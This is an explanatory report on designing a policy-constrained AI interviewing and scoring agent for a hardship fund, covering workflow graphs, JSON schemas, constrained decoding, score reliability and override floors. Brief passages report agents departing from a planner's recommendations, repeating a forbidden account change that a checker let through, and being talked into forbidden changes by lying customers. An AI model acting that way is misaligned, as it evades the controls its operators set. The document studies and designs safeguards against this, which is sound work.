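The replication on a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, gives weaker support for the forced shortlist than the overall accuracy figures suggest. Accuracy over the six positions was 96.7 per cent with the shortlist and 86.7 per cent without it. But in a separate test of the hardest position, Llama was right in all 20 runs without a shortlist, so a shortlist could not have improved its accuracy there. In the same test, when Llama was given the planner's ranking but could depart from it, it rejected the correct recommendation in 90 per cent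 of runs and was right in only 10 per cent. Gemini models in the same position overrode the planner in at most 5 per cent of runs. A designer who offers the permitted moves as advice is therefore relying on the model to follow it, and model families differ in how often they do.

Sun and colleagues also gave Llama a deliberately misleading graph as text. Llama was right in four of ten runs with that graph, six of ten with no graph and ten of ten with a correct one. They report a p-value of 0.011 for the difference between the misleading graph and no graph, but a difference of two runs in ten could easily be chance. That p-value fits the difference between the misleading graph and the correct one. A weaker Gemini model scored 80 per cent with a correct graph in its prompt, 10 per cent with no graph and 4 per cent with a corrupted one.

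### Placing each condition before the action it permits

PolicyGuide's graphs place an authorisation step before every action that changes a customer's account, and everything the policy requires comes before that step. To cancel an order, the agent must find the order, confirm that its status is "pending", obtain one of the reasons the policy accepts and get the customer's agreement. The graph authorises the cancellation only after these steps, and a further step checks that it went through. A lookup must confirm any facts about eligibility, but the customer's word is enough for choices and consent. This distinction also helped against customers who lied about their eligibility. These customers obtained a forbidden change in 8.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 20.0 per cent when the agent worked alone.

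Many systems check only at the moment of the account change. Kang and colleagues prove that this is too late for some violations. A partial run is valid if it can still be completed in a way that complies with the policy. The first action that makes a run invalid is its first deviation. A perfect check can keep every run valid if and only if it takes place before every action that could be a first deviation, because no later step can make an invalid run valid again. For example, if the fund's agent asks an applicant about religion, a perfect check on the payment an hour later does not undo the question. The fund therefore has to check questions before the applicant sees them and routes before they take effect.

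The audit of the telephone tasks shows how often agents reach a correct result through a faulty procedure. Two of the researchers separately listed the required order of events and reconciled their lists. The agent alone reached the right result in the right order in only 17.5 per cent of runs. The share was 56.2 per cent with PolicyGuide and 13.1 per cent with a check placed only at the account change.

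As tested, PolicyGuide is closer to firm advice than to enforcement. It removes the first unauthorised change an agent attempts after a customer's message and sends back a correction, but it then lets further attempts through until the customer writes again. When the researchers forced an agent to repeat the forbidden action immediately, the software allowed it in all 13 test cases. They list continuous blocking as future work. The verifier is also a language model, so it can misjudge whether the agent has met a condition. It made conversations more than five times as long and cost about 40 cents each.

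The hardship fund can avoid most of this expense because its guards check whether a record contains 14 entries or whether a number exceeds 500, which ordinary software can do instantly and as often as necessary. A verifier model is worth using only for conditions that can be checked only from the conversation, such as whether the applicant agreed to let the fund contact the landlord. Software could check even that condition if the fund had the applicant press a button to agree.

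### How much freedom to give over the questions

Under the strictest arrangement, the software shows each approved question word for word. Every applicant gets the same question, and its reviewers know exactly what applicants will see. But an applicant who misunderstands the question gets the same words again, and someone who opens with "the boiler died on Tuesday and my son is two" will find it odd to be asked whether a child lives in the home. For the facts behind the emergency rule, asking again is worth the irritation because it gives the fund a second chance to record them correctly.

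If the agent chooses the order of the questions, the interview follows the applicant's own account. However, the interview then cannot be tested completely, because 14 questions have about 87 billion possible orders. The fund can reduce the risk by always asking the four questions about food, heat, children and medical dependence first, just as NHS Pathways starts with threats to life. An applicant whose phone battery dies after five minutes will then have given the most important facts.

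A model that can choose the order of its questions can easily leave some out. In *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026) describe Symptio, a program that takes a patient's history in the waiting room. The patient describes the problem in their own words, and a model enters what it can into fields taken from three checklists that doctors use. It then asks only about relevant fields that are still empty or vague, and the conversation ends when none are left. If the model's output is in the wrong format, the software allows two corrections and then flags the case for manual review.

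In 100 simulated cases, Symptio captured 2,365 of 2,400 expected items correctly. It made 58 errors, including 31 omissions and 18 additions that nothing in the case supported. All the errors fell in 13 cases, averaging about 4.5 each, so the overall accuracy overstates how well Symptio did in those cases. In one, the record omitted the patient's reported pain score of 8 out of 10. In another, the patient said there was no fever, but the record showed a low-grade fever. A program that asks only about gaps is especially likely to miss this second kind of mistake, because the field already has a value. Zaitseva and colleagues rated 28 errors as medium severity and none as high, but their team wrote the cases with a model's help and no independent clinicians assessed the results. They conclude that a physician must check every record.

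The fund can adopt the useful part of this method by letting software skip a question when the application form already holds the answer in a fixed field. But the agent should not be able to skip an emergency question by inferring that the applicant has already answered it.

Rephrasing a question helps people who did not understand it the first time, and lets it refer to what the applicant has just said. But it can also change what the question means. A proud person with no heating may say yes to "Has the home been without heating since yesterday?" but also say yes to "Are you managing to keep warm?", which would hide the problem. A second approved wording for each question provides much of the benefit without this risk.

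Follow-up questions that the model writes itself can add the most detail but give the designer the least control, because nobody has reviewed them. Strictly speaking, they are not part of an approved question set. A designer can approve the main questions, limit the number of follow-ups and filter their wording, but an improper question may still pass the filter.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of these freedoms. Their program worked from fixed main questions. A small model, run on the researchers' own server, decided whether the respondent had already answered a question, rephrased questions to fit earlier answers and wrote a limited number of follow-ups. The researchers randomly assigned university students to a text chat about seeking help with their studies, with either the program or one of two trained but non-expert human interviewers.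 The students knew whether their interviewer was a program or a person. The analysis covers 41 interviews, 20 by the program and 21 by people.

| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Text from the respondent, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Relevance of answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
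| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Interviews by the program and by people both had a median length of about 29 minutes. The program collected more in that time because it took three seconds to produce a question, while people took 39. The differences in the length and specificity of answers could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that human interviewers get answers up to about 0.7 points more specific. Seven of the program's 20 interviews ended because they reached the researchers' limit of 44 questions, rather than through the model's judgement.

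Two details matter more to the hardship fund than the averages. Five students, all interviewed by the program, used the skip button a total of 22 times. The fund has to record a skipped question as skipped, because treating it as a "no" could switch off the emergency rule. On the first day, the program also repeated questions and in one case produced long passages unrelated to the interview. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system, but at a benefits office those interviews would have been with real applicants.

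*Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) goes further and lets the model write every question. Its job interviewer receives a rubric that describes low, medium and high levels of each skill, and asks questions intended to fill in the gaps. After each answer, a second model updates an estimate of the applicant's levels. Across 180 simulated interviews of 12 turns, the final estimate identified the correct one of six applicant profiles 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent from the résumé alone, the same as guessing. Interviewers that could see the rubric drew out more information than those that could not. However, GPT-5 played the applicant, the interviewer and the judge, so the result shows that the method can work on cooperative and consistent respondents, while real applicants forget things, get nervous and misread questions.

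### AI interviews in real hiring

The best evidence that an AI interview can improve a consequential decision comes from recruitment. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at the recruitment company micro1. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with the company. For each job, micro1's system lists the skills to assess. The AI interviewer asks an opening question about each skill and then writes its own follow-ups. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs. A recruiter receives ratings for each skill and decides whom to shortlist.

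In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four kinds of technical job and 1,108 completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned these candidates to recruiters who saw the interview report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automatic résumé score. Hiring managers interviewed everyone on the recruiters' shortlists without knowing which group each candidate came from. They passed 46 per cent of the candidates chosen with the report and 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The estimated difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 1 and 34 points.

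The second experiment made the AI interview part of the application for a junior engineering job with 34,493 applicants. Shortlisted candidates from the group with AI interviews passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often, but the standard error was 11.8 points, so this result on its own could be due to chance. One reason for the improvement was that the AI interview exposed exaggeration. About 21 per cent of those who completed it listed a required skill on their résumé but, according to the system, showed no proficiency in it.

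These results support using the interview to inform a person who decides. They do not show how much the follow-up questions contributed, because no group was interviewed with fixed questions alone. The results also come from hiring for junior technical jobs, where Aka and colleagues expect the benefit to be largest because short résumés give recruiters so little information. They do not include any measure of job performance after hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested similar technology in hiring for customer-service jobs, where interviewers look for quite different skills.

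About three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Five months later, those who had completed it were more likely to report a new job, even if they had failed it, so Aka and colleagues suggest that the interview partly selected for motivation. They also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues with roughly 3,000 applicants for technology jobs. Requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number who continued by about 53 per cent, and the effect was strongest among women and the best-qualified. An employer with thousands of applicants may welcome having fewer to consider, but a hardship fund cannot, because someone who gives up halfway may be ill, frightened or out of phone credit. The fund's graph therefore sends unfinished interviews to a caseworker instead of letting them lapse.

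The evidence supports a fairly strict interview for the fund. The agent asks the four emergency questions first, word for word. It chooses the order of the other ten, each of which has two approved wordings. It may also ask one follow-up per question, chosen from a short reviewed list, such as "When did this start?" or "Has anyone offered to help with this?" A follow-up uses the question's single retry, so the 289-minute limit still holds.

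### Faults in the graph and their traces in the logs

Software enforces a faulty graph as reliably as a good one. In *Who Verifies the Graph?*, Rovai (2026) deleted one link from the graph that a program uses to certify agents' actions. The program then certified and carried out harmful actions that made up 15.3 per cent of all the actions proposed in the test.

Some faults in a graph can be found before release. The software that built PolicyGuide's graphs checked whether every step was reachable and whether every account-changing tool had an authorisation step. It flagged one tool, which switches off data roaming, because no path authorised it. The researchers found that the policy never lets the agent switch roaming off, so the omission was correct. An automatic check can find such a gap, but someone who knows the policy has to decide whether it is a mistake.

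Other faults appear only when applicants start to use the workflow, and each has its own signature in the logs.

| Fault | Example at the hardship fund | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| A missing branch | The graph has no path for someone whose home burned down | Handovers pile up at one step, with similar reasons |
| An answer that fits no option | "Is the heating working?" allows yes or no, and the applicant has borrowed a heater | One question has far more retries and "unclear" marks than the rest |
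| An omitted question | No question covers medical equipment that needs electricity | The interview looks normal, but caseworkers keep ringing applicants for the same fact |
| A guard that is too strict | Scoring requires every listed document when any one would do | Cases run out of time at the same step |
| A guard that tests nothing | A field in the form is filled in by default | The guard has not refused a single move in months |

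The second fault can go unnoticed, because an applicant who sees only "yes" and "no" may pick the nearer one and carry on, leaving a misleading answer in the log that looks normal. Adding "neither of these" with a box for an explanation lets staff count these cases. An omitted question is even harder to find among automatic payments, because no caseworker looks at those cases or rings the applicant. The fund can discover it there only by having staff review a sample of paid applications.

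People also leave the path without anyone having made a mistake. Shi and colleagues sort these departures into changing the request, jumping ahead or back, and not answering the question. For example, an applicant who asked for 480 might change the request by mentioning during the interview that the repair will now cost 650. The amount rule must run on the new figure, so the agent needs a permitted move that sends the applicant back to the form to correct the amount. If the applicant answers the ninth question while replying to the third, the agent can record both answers, but it should ask the applicant to confirm the ninth answer before closing that question. If an answer is evasive, the agent uses the retry and records "unclear" if the next answer is also evasive.

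The handover can also fail. PolicyGuide produced a wrong final result in 18 of 160 telephone runs. In ten of these, it transferred the customer to a person too early, when a permitted repair was available. In the other eight, the need for a transfer was stated but the agent never carried it out. A fund that relied on the transcript would read that the case was being passed to a colleague and assume that a colleague had it. To prevent this, the software can place the case in the caseworker's queue and send the message only after the queue has confirmed it.

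Adding a branch to repair a graph can break an existing path. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* recommends never altering a graph while it is in use. Each change produces a new numbered version, and the software records which version governed each case. If complaints rise after the fund rewords its question about heating, staff can compare applicants who saw the old wording with those who saw the new one.

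## Making the model's scores checkable

At the scoring step, the hardship fund's agent returns three scores and a proposed route, and other software acts on them. If the agent returns only "urgency: 3", that software can check only that the score lies between 0 and 4. Requiring the agent to return the passage behind each score as well lets the software check more and lets a caseworker see what the agent relied on.

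### A schema for the three scores

The fund writes its schema for JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. The part for urgency looks like this:

```
"urgency": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "quote":  { "type": "string", "maxLength": 300 },
    "source": { "enum": ["interview", "file_1", "file_2", "none"] },
    "score":  { "enum": [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, "insufficient evidence"] }
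  },
  "required": ["quote", "source", "score"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

An "enum" lists the only values a field may take. The scores for evidence and fit have the same three fields, and one more field holds the proposed route. The amount requested does not appear, because software already has it from the form.

The quote comes before the score because a model generates text from left to right. If the score came first, the model could produce a number and then select a passage to support it.

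If the applicant never said when the money was needed, the agent can score urgency as "insufficient evidence" instead of having to give a number. A 0 means that the applicant's own words show the need can wait. An application with "insufficient evidence" on any score goes at least to a caseworker.

The schema limits the values but does not define them, so the prompt needs a written scale. A 3 for urgency might mean serious harm within a week, and a 4 might mean serious harm within a day.

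### Two ways to get conforming output

One way is to stop the model from writing anything else. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it knows. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the new probability of a permitted token *s* as

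P′(*s*) = P(*s*) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the model had given to permitted tokens. Suppose that, at the urgency score, the model gives 0.5 to "3", 0.3 to "2" and 0.2 to "high". Z is then 0.8, so "3" rises to 0.625, "2" rises to 0.375 and "high" becomes impossible.

The constraint divides the probability of the whole correct answer by the product of these Z values. None of them exceeds 1, so the probability cannot fall. Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the prompt and prior reasoning are the same with and without the constraint, and that the schema permits the correct answer. A schema without "insufficient evidence" does not permit the correct answer whenever the evidence is thin. Wrong answers that fit the schema can also become more likely, as the "2" or the "3" does here.

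The other way is to let the model write freely and check the result. If the output fails, the software prompts the model again, and if the last retry also fails, it uses the fallback. This works with any model, but retries add expense and delay and may never succeed, according to a case study on the JSON Schema website about a vendor of constrained decoding. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), which tested five small models on 14 tasks, offers some support for this criticism. Without constraints, four of the models produced output that fitted the schema in only 79 to 93 per cent of tasks. With constraints, all five reached 100 per cent. The four models' failures persisted across repeated samples and different randomness settings, so a model that writes a price as text will probably do so again on the retry.

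The large providers' versions of constrained decoding also have limits. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accept only part of the JSON Schema standard, and that none produced valid output for a 369-field schema for company filings. The fund's schema is much smaller, with ten fields.

Checking scores afterwards also makes an unclear prompt easier to detect. The software logs an urgency of "high" as a failed attempt, and staff can see from repeated failures that the prompt is unclear. With constrained decoding, the same prompt produces a valid score, such as 2 or 3, and nobody notices the problem. The fund can use constrained decoding and still validate every output, since a response may be cut short. But it should first run its prompt without constraints on some old files to see what the model would have written.

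### Whether a forced format lowers quality

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. In November 2024, .txt, a company that develops constrained decoding software, published Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt re-ran three of the tasks with the same model and found slightly higher scores with structure than without (for example, 77 against 73 per cent on a puzzle about the last letters of names). Kurt's main complaint was that the original comparison used unequal prompts. One JSON prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), a separate re-test, accepted that the original study had major flaws but still concluded that structure can reduce performance.

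Newer experiments measure the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, asking for a format lowered scores on the three reasoning tests by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost nothing when asked for a format, and some of their scores rose. Nguyen and colleagues gave open models identical prompts with and without enforcement, and found that accuracy was generally as good or better with enforcement. Most of the gain came from limiting the permitted values, for example to one of four letters.

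*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests the opposite. Across its three models, the request changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. The results conflict on where the loss arises, but all suggest that it depends heavily on the model. An organisation that runs a small open model on its own computers has more reason to worry about lost accuracy than one that uses a recent commercial model.

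Most of these tests use problems with one right answer, so they are weak evidence about scoring a hardship claim. But Lee and colleagues found an easy remedy. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy when it reasoned freely before filling in the format. This can be done with a second call to the model or, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed in January, with a single call that switches from free to constrained text partway through. The fund's agent can write a paragraph of notes on the application before it fills in the ten fields.

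### Format, agreement and judgement

An output can be right or wrong in three separate ways, and each needs a different check.

| Check | Example at the hardship fund | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The format is right | Urgency has one of its six permitted values | Schema validation |
| The fields agree with each other and with the records | The quote occurs in the file named as its source | Ordinary code that can read the case record |
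| The judgement is right | A failed boiler in January, with a toddler in the home, deserves a 4 | A person, on a sample of cases |

Models now pass the first check almost every time. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extracted facts from encyclopedia text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, fitted the schema in 99.3 per cent of cases, but it got only 79.8 per cent of individual values right, and only 46.9 per cent of its records were right in every field. The benchmark's developers entered their own model, and the scoring was strict, since "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American". But strict marking alone can't explain so large a gap. The best model's accuracy on individual values fell from 83.0 per cent on encyclopedia text to 23.7 per cent on the meeting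 transcripts, which were much longer. A fund that gives its agent a long interview to read should expect more errors than it saw with short letters.

Small models show the same gap. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls it "wrong answer, valid schema". One of Chavan's tasks required a web search and an email. Under constraints, a model with one billion parameters produced both calls with every required field, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

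Designers leave out the second check most often, although ordinary code can do much of it. For the fund, code can confirm that each quote occurs in its source, that "insufficient evidence" comes with an empty quote, and that nobody received a 4 for evidence without uploading a readable file. It can also check that the eviction date in the letter matches the date the applicant gave. If any of these tests fails, the software treats the output like one that broke the schema.

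### Microsoft's shift logs

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization*, an engineering report from June 2026, describes a system that turned the log of an industrial shift into a summary for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. A single prompt gave the model the whole log and asked for the whole summary. Every output passed the format check as valid JSON, but the system was unusable because no output met the data contract, the agreed list of sections that other systems depended on. Sections were missing or contained empty lists, so a crew member could not tell whether the shift had been quiet or the model had dropped something.

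Valid JSON only means that the syntax is correct. A schema with required fields would have ensured that every section was present, but an empty list could still have passed. If the schema had required at least one entry in each list, the model might have added a false incident to the record of a shift that had none.

The engineers repaired the system by listing every output field in a spreadsheet and asking whether its value already existed in the input. More than half the fields, including times, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions, only needed copying. They then divided the work into four passes:

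1. Software copies those fields from the log.
2. The model decides which section each entry belongs in and how to classify it, and labels every answer with the entry's identification number.
3. Software merges the two. If the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.
4. The model links each conclusion in the finished summary to the log entries that support it.

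This raised compliance from 0 to 47 per cent. The engineers then compared the failures with the inputs and found that the operator had logged no system conditions in any of the failing shifts. The software had no way to record that nothing had happened. They had the software write an entry stating what it had checked and that it had found nothing, and compliance rose to 73 per cent and then to 100.

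The test used 15 synthetic logs. The final figure measures only whether the required sections had content, and the software now writes some of that content itself, so the figure is not evidence that the model classified the entries correctly. Microsoft describes the fourth pass as the least validated. The method still transfers well to the hardship fund. If an applicant uploads no letters, software should write "no files received" in the case record instead of leaving that entry to the agent.

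### How steady the scores are

A score that passes the first two checks may still change when the model scores the same case again. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision*, a July 2026 preprint, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models produced 4,600 ratings of sample answers to ten job interview questions, using a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The answers came from a popular collection of interview advice on GitHub, and no human interviewer rated them for comparison.

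The models used little of the scale. "Leaning Hire" accounted for 77.2 per cent of the ratings, "Strong Hire" for 0.4 per cent and "No Hire" for none. The preprint turns this into an effective number of categories with the formula

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of ratings in each category. Five equally common categories would give 5, and the observed shares give 2.03. The preprint calls this scale collapse, but the design cannot establish that the models are unable to use the whole scale. All ten answers were examples that people had recommended as good, so a competent judge might also have given most of them similar ratings. A fair test would include some terrible answers.

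More troubling, some ratings changed when the models scored the same answers again, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which compares real differences between answers with noise between repeats and equals 1 when repeats match perfectly. It ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4-pro. According to the preprint's text, only one model passed the usual threshold of 0.75 for good reliability, but its table shows three.

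A model can have a low correlation even when its repeated ratings usually match. GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of only 0.34, although all its repeats matched in 60 to 80 per cent of the groups tested. It gave nearly every answer the same rating, so even a little noise was large compared with the differences between its ratings. A fund should therefore check both how often repeats match and how well the scores separate strong cases from weak ones.

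The models also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.52, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answers about conflict and tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated them "Leaning Hire". These tests date from March 2026, and newer models may be more consistent, but replacing one model with another can still change who passes, so the fund has to recheck its cut-offs whenever it switches models.

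### Pass or fail, grades and points

The format of the score affects which differences a model detects. In *Can AI Judge You?*, a November audit of AI in hiring, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each job had a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications, and variants with one to three missing or one to three extra. Four open-weight models judged every résumé 20 times in each score format. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the average judgement fell when the résumé lacked one required qualification.

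| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

The choice between shortlisting and rejecting was the least sensitive, and the 0 to 100 score was the most sensitive with three of the four models. But this measure favours fine scales, because a half-point fall in the average counts as a success even if it is only noise.

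A model's score can also fall without changing its decision. When MiniMax-M3 could no longer see three required qualifications for a software job, its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a pass mark of 60 would be strict for one model and lenient for another.

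In a fourth format, the model labelled each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but the rate at which they detected the three missing ones ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the audit had models compare two résumés side by side, they chose the stronger one much more often if it came second. The fund avoids that problem by scoring each application separately.

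### Deferring when the evidence is thin

A system that can only give a low score cannot distinguish a candidate who lacks a qualification from one who didn't mention it. Alsayed (2026) tested a way to separate these cases in *When AI Should Not Decide*. For each of three criteria, the model labelled an interview answer as positive, negative or insufficient evidence and gave a supporting quote. Code checked that the quote occurred in the answer and then applied fixed rules. Verified negative evidence on any criterion meant "do not advance", verified positive evidence on all three meant "advance", and anything else meant "defer".

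Alsayed compared this with a simpler method, in which the model scored each criterion from 1 to 4 and code took the average. An average of 3 or more meant "advance", 1.5 or less meant "do not advance", and anything in between meant "defer". Another version of the evidence method required the same decision on three wordings of an answer if an AI annotator had judged them equivalent. The table gives the results for two sets of 216 answers each.

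| Method | Decided, validation set | Disagreed | Decided, final test | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.7% | 6.2% | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| Evidence labels | 91.7% | 13.1% | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Labels with checked quotes | 88.9% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| Checked quotes and three wordings | 76.9% | 9.0% | 85.2% | 3.8% |

"Disagreed" is the share of non-deferred decisions that differed from the reference labels. AI produced most of these labels and wrote all the answers, so the table measures agreement between models, not accuracy about real candidates.

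The average score had the lowest disagreement because it left more cases undecided. In the final test it deferred 62 answers, compared with 16 for the evidence labels. At the same rates, a fund with 1,000 applications would send caseworkers about 290 using the average score and 75 using the evidence labels. Which method is better depends on how many cases the staff can review and how much harm a wrong decision does.

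Checking quotes changed little because nearly all the quotes in the final test were genuine, and a genuine quote can still support the wrong conclusion. Requiring three matching decisions led to 11 more deferred answers in that test, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Typically, two wordings led to "advance" and the third to "defer".

The remaining disagreements clustered in answers written to contain too little information. For these answers, the plain evidence labels disagreed with the reference in 7 of 58 decisions, so a model may not defer when it should, even when it has the option. The fund's code can help by changing a score to "insufficient evidence" when it cannot find the supporting quote in the source.

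### One overall score or many small answers

The fund could also ask the model four narrower questions instead of asking for an urgency score. Will something irreversible, such as an eviction, happen within a week? Has the household lost something essential? Will waiting a month make the problem worse? Has the applicant run out of other help? The model answers yes, partly, no or "not stated", with a quote for every answer except "not stated". Code counts each yes as 1, each partly as 0.5 and each no as 0, then rounds the total up to a whole number. For example, two yeses, one partly and one no add up to 2.5, which becomes 3. If any answer is "not stated", the urgency score becomes "insufficient evidence".

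This makes a score much easier to inspect, because a caseworker who doubts the 3 can see which answer produced it and correct only that answer. The fund, not the model, decides how much each question counts. A rule in code can also prevent strong answers from making up for a weak one. Alsayed's method averages the scores, so a candidate with 4, 4 and 1 gets a 3 and advances despite the 1.

The evidence is mixed on whether small answers are also more accurate. When code adds up the answers, independent errors partly cancel, but errors that come from the same misread letter do not. The weakest model in Roy and colleagues' audit missed about three-quarters of the removed qualifications when it had to label them one by one, and a total based on such labels would be wrong too. A checklist also omits anything its designers did not think of, such as an applicant's mention that a violent former partner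 has found the address. The agent can still hand such a case to a caseworker, whatever the total.

The reason to use small answers is that people can check them. That is enough to justify the fund using them for urgency, where the questions are fairly factual. The question "How closely does the request match what the fund pays for?" is harder to divide into smaller questions, and a single score with a quote may work just as well.

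### Cases near a cut-off

Small variations in a score matter only when they change what happens to someone. Suppose the fund lets code choose between payment and review, and the code pays automatically when the evidence and fit scores total at least 6 out of 8 and no rule requires more caution. Of the 1,000 applications in a month, 300 have a total of 5 or 6, on either side of the cut-off. If scoring them again would move 10 per cent of them across it, 30 outcomes a month depend on chance.

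Nobody can tell from a single run which 30 they are. The problem may not show up in the monthly statistics either, because if 15 applications move up and 15 move down, the number of automatic payments stays the same. The fund can estimate the rate by scoring old files repeatedly before release.

A cut-off can miss more cases on new data than it was set to miss. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, studied small decision models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Li set a cut-off on half the data to miss 5 per cent of the cases that needed attention, then tested it on the other half. The miss rate exceeded 5 per cent in roughly half of the random splits. With only 100 to 200 relevant cases to learn from, it reached 10 to 17 per cent in the worst splits. The fund should therefore choose its cut-off on one set of old files and test it on another.

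Li also found that reversing the order of the options changed 30 per cent of one model's answers and 2 per cent of another's, and that rewording the instructions changed both models' accuracy by 5 to 15 points. A seemingly cosmetic edit, such as listing the scores from 4 down to 0, can move people across a cut-off, so the fund should retest after any change to the prompt or schema.

Raising the cut-off to 7 would send every application with a total of 6 to a caseworker, but it would also create a new boundary between 6 and 7. Chance always decides some cases at a boundary, so the designer should choose what happens on each side of it with that in mind. The fund either pays each of the 30 applicants immediately or sends them to a caseworker, so the unlucky ones wait longer. If an employer used the same scores to either shortlist or reject people, chance would decide whether 30 applicants a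 month got an interview. If people review a band of scores between the two outcomes, and that band is wider than the usual variation in the scores, a rescore is unlikely to turn a rejection into an interview.

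## Writing rules that override the model

When a two-year-old is sleeping in an unheated flat, the fund already knows what should happen, so it writes an override for such cases instead of leaving them to chance. It can still let chance decide a borderline request for a washing machine.

### Forced outcomes, floors and fallbacks

Let *e* be the record of a case, *m*(*e*) the route the model proposes and *r*(*e*) the route the software carries out. The fund's routes are still numbered from 0 for automatic payment to 2 for same-day review.

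A forced outcome replaces the proposal with the route *c*(*e*) that policy prescribes:

*r*(*e*) = *c*(*e*)

The fund might use such a rule to send all applications from its own employees to caseworker review. The model then cannot make the handling of these cases more or less cautious.

A floor, *f*(*e*), works as a minimum:

*r*(*e*) = max(*m*(*e*), *f*(*e*))

A fallback, *d*(*e*), fills the gap when the model returns nothing usable:

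*r*(*e*) = *d*(*e*), if *m*(*e*) is missing or invalid

The software has to test for invalid output first, since it cannot compare a missing proposal with a floor. The designer chooses what counts as invalid. Pacella and colleagues' onboarding system, which uses all three kinds of rule, also rejects an output without a stated reason, because nobody can audit an unexplained decision.

### Why no route falls below its floor

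With a floor and a suitable fallback in place, *r*(*e*) ≥ *f*(*e*) for every case. The proof takes two steps:

1. If the model's output is valid, *r*(*e*) is the larger of *m*(*e*) and *f*(*e*), so it is at least *f*(*e*).
2. If the output is invalid, *r*(*e*) is *d*(*e*), and the designer has chosen a fallback for which *d*(*e*) ≥ *f*(*e*).

The argument covers every output, because each is either valid or invalid. It doesn't depend on any facts about the model, so it holds for a bad model as well as a good one.

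The guarantee is useful only if the fields in the record and the rule itself are correct. If the record wrongly shows a working boiler, the software computes a floor of 0, and a guarantee that the route will not fall below 0 is worthless. If a clerk types 5,000 instead of 500 into the amount rule, the software enforces the wrong limit.

The fallback must also meet the floor. The fund sets it to *d*(*e*) = max(1, *f*(*e*)), which gives same-day review in an emergency and ordinary review otherwise. If the fund sent every invalid output to ordinary caseworker review, a family without heat would wait in the ordinary queue because of a formatting error.

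Taking a maximum also requires the designer to rank the routes from least to most cautious, which can be hard. Automatic payment, for example, gets money to a cold family sooner than same-day review does, so either could be called the more cautious route. The fund ranks its routes by how soon a person looks at the case, which is defensible because a caseworker can arrange more than the 320 the family asked for. If colleagues cannot agree on a ranking, a forced outcome is better.

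### Several rules at once

When several floors apply to one case, the strictest wins:

*f*(*e*) = max(*f*₁(*e*), *f*₂(*e*), …, *f*ₖ(*e*))

A request for 650 from an unheated home with a child has a floor of 1 under the amount rule and 2 under the emergency rule, so it goes to same-day review. The combined value is itself a floor, and the same proof covers it. Floors never contradict each other, and a new one cannot weaken an old one. But because floors can only raise the level of review, they cannot correct a model that is too cautious, and each one the fund adds can send more cases to its caseworkers.

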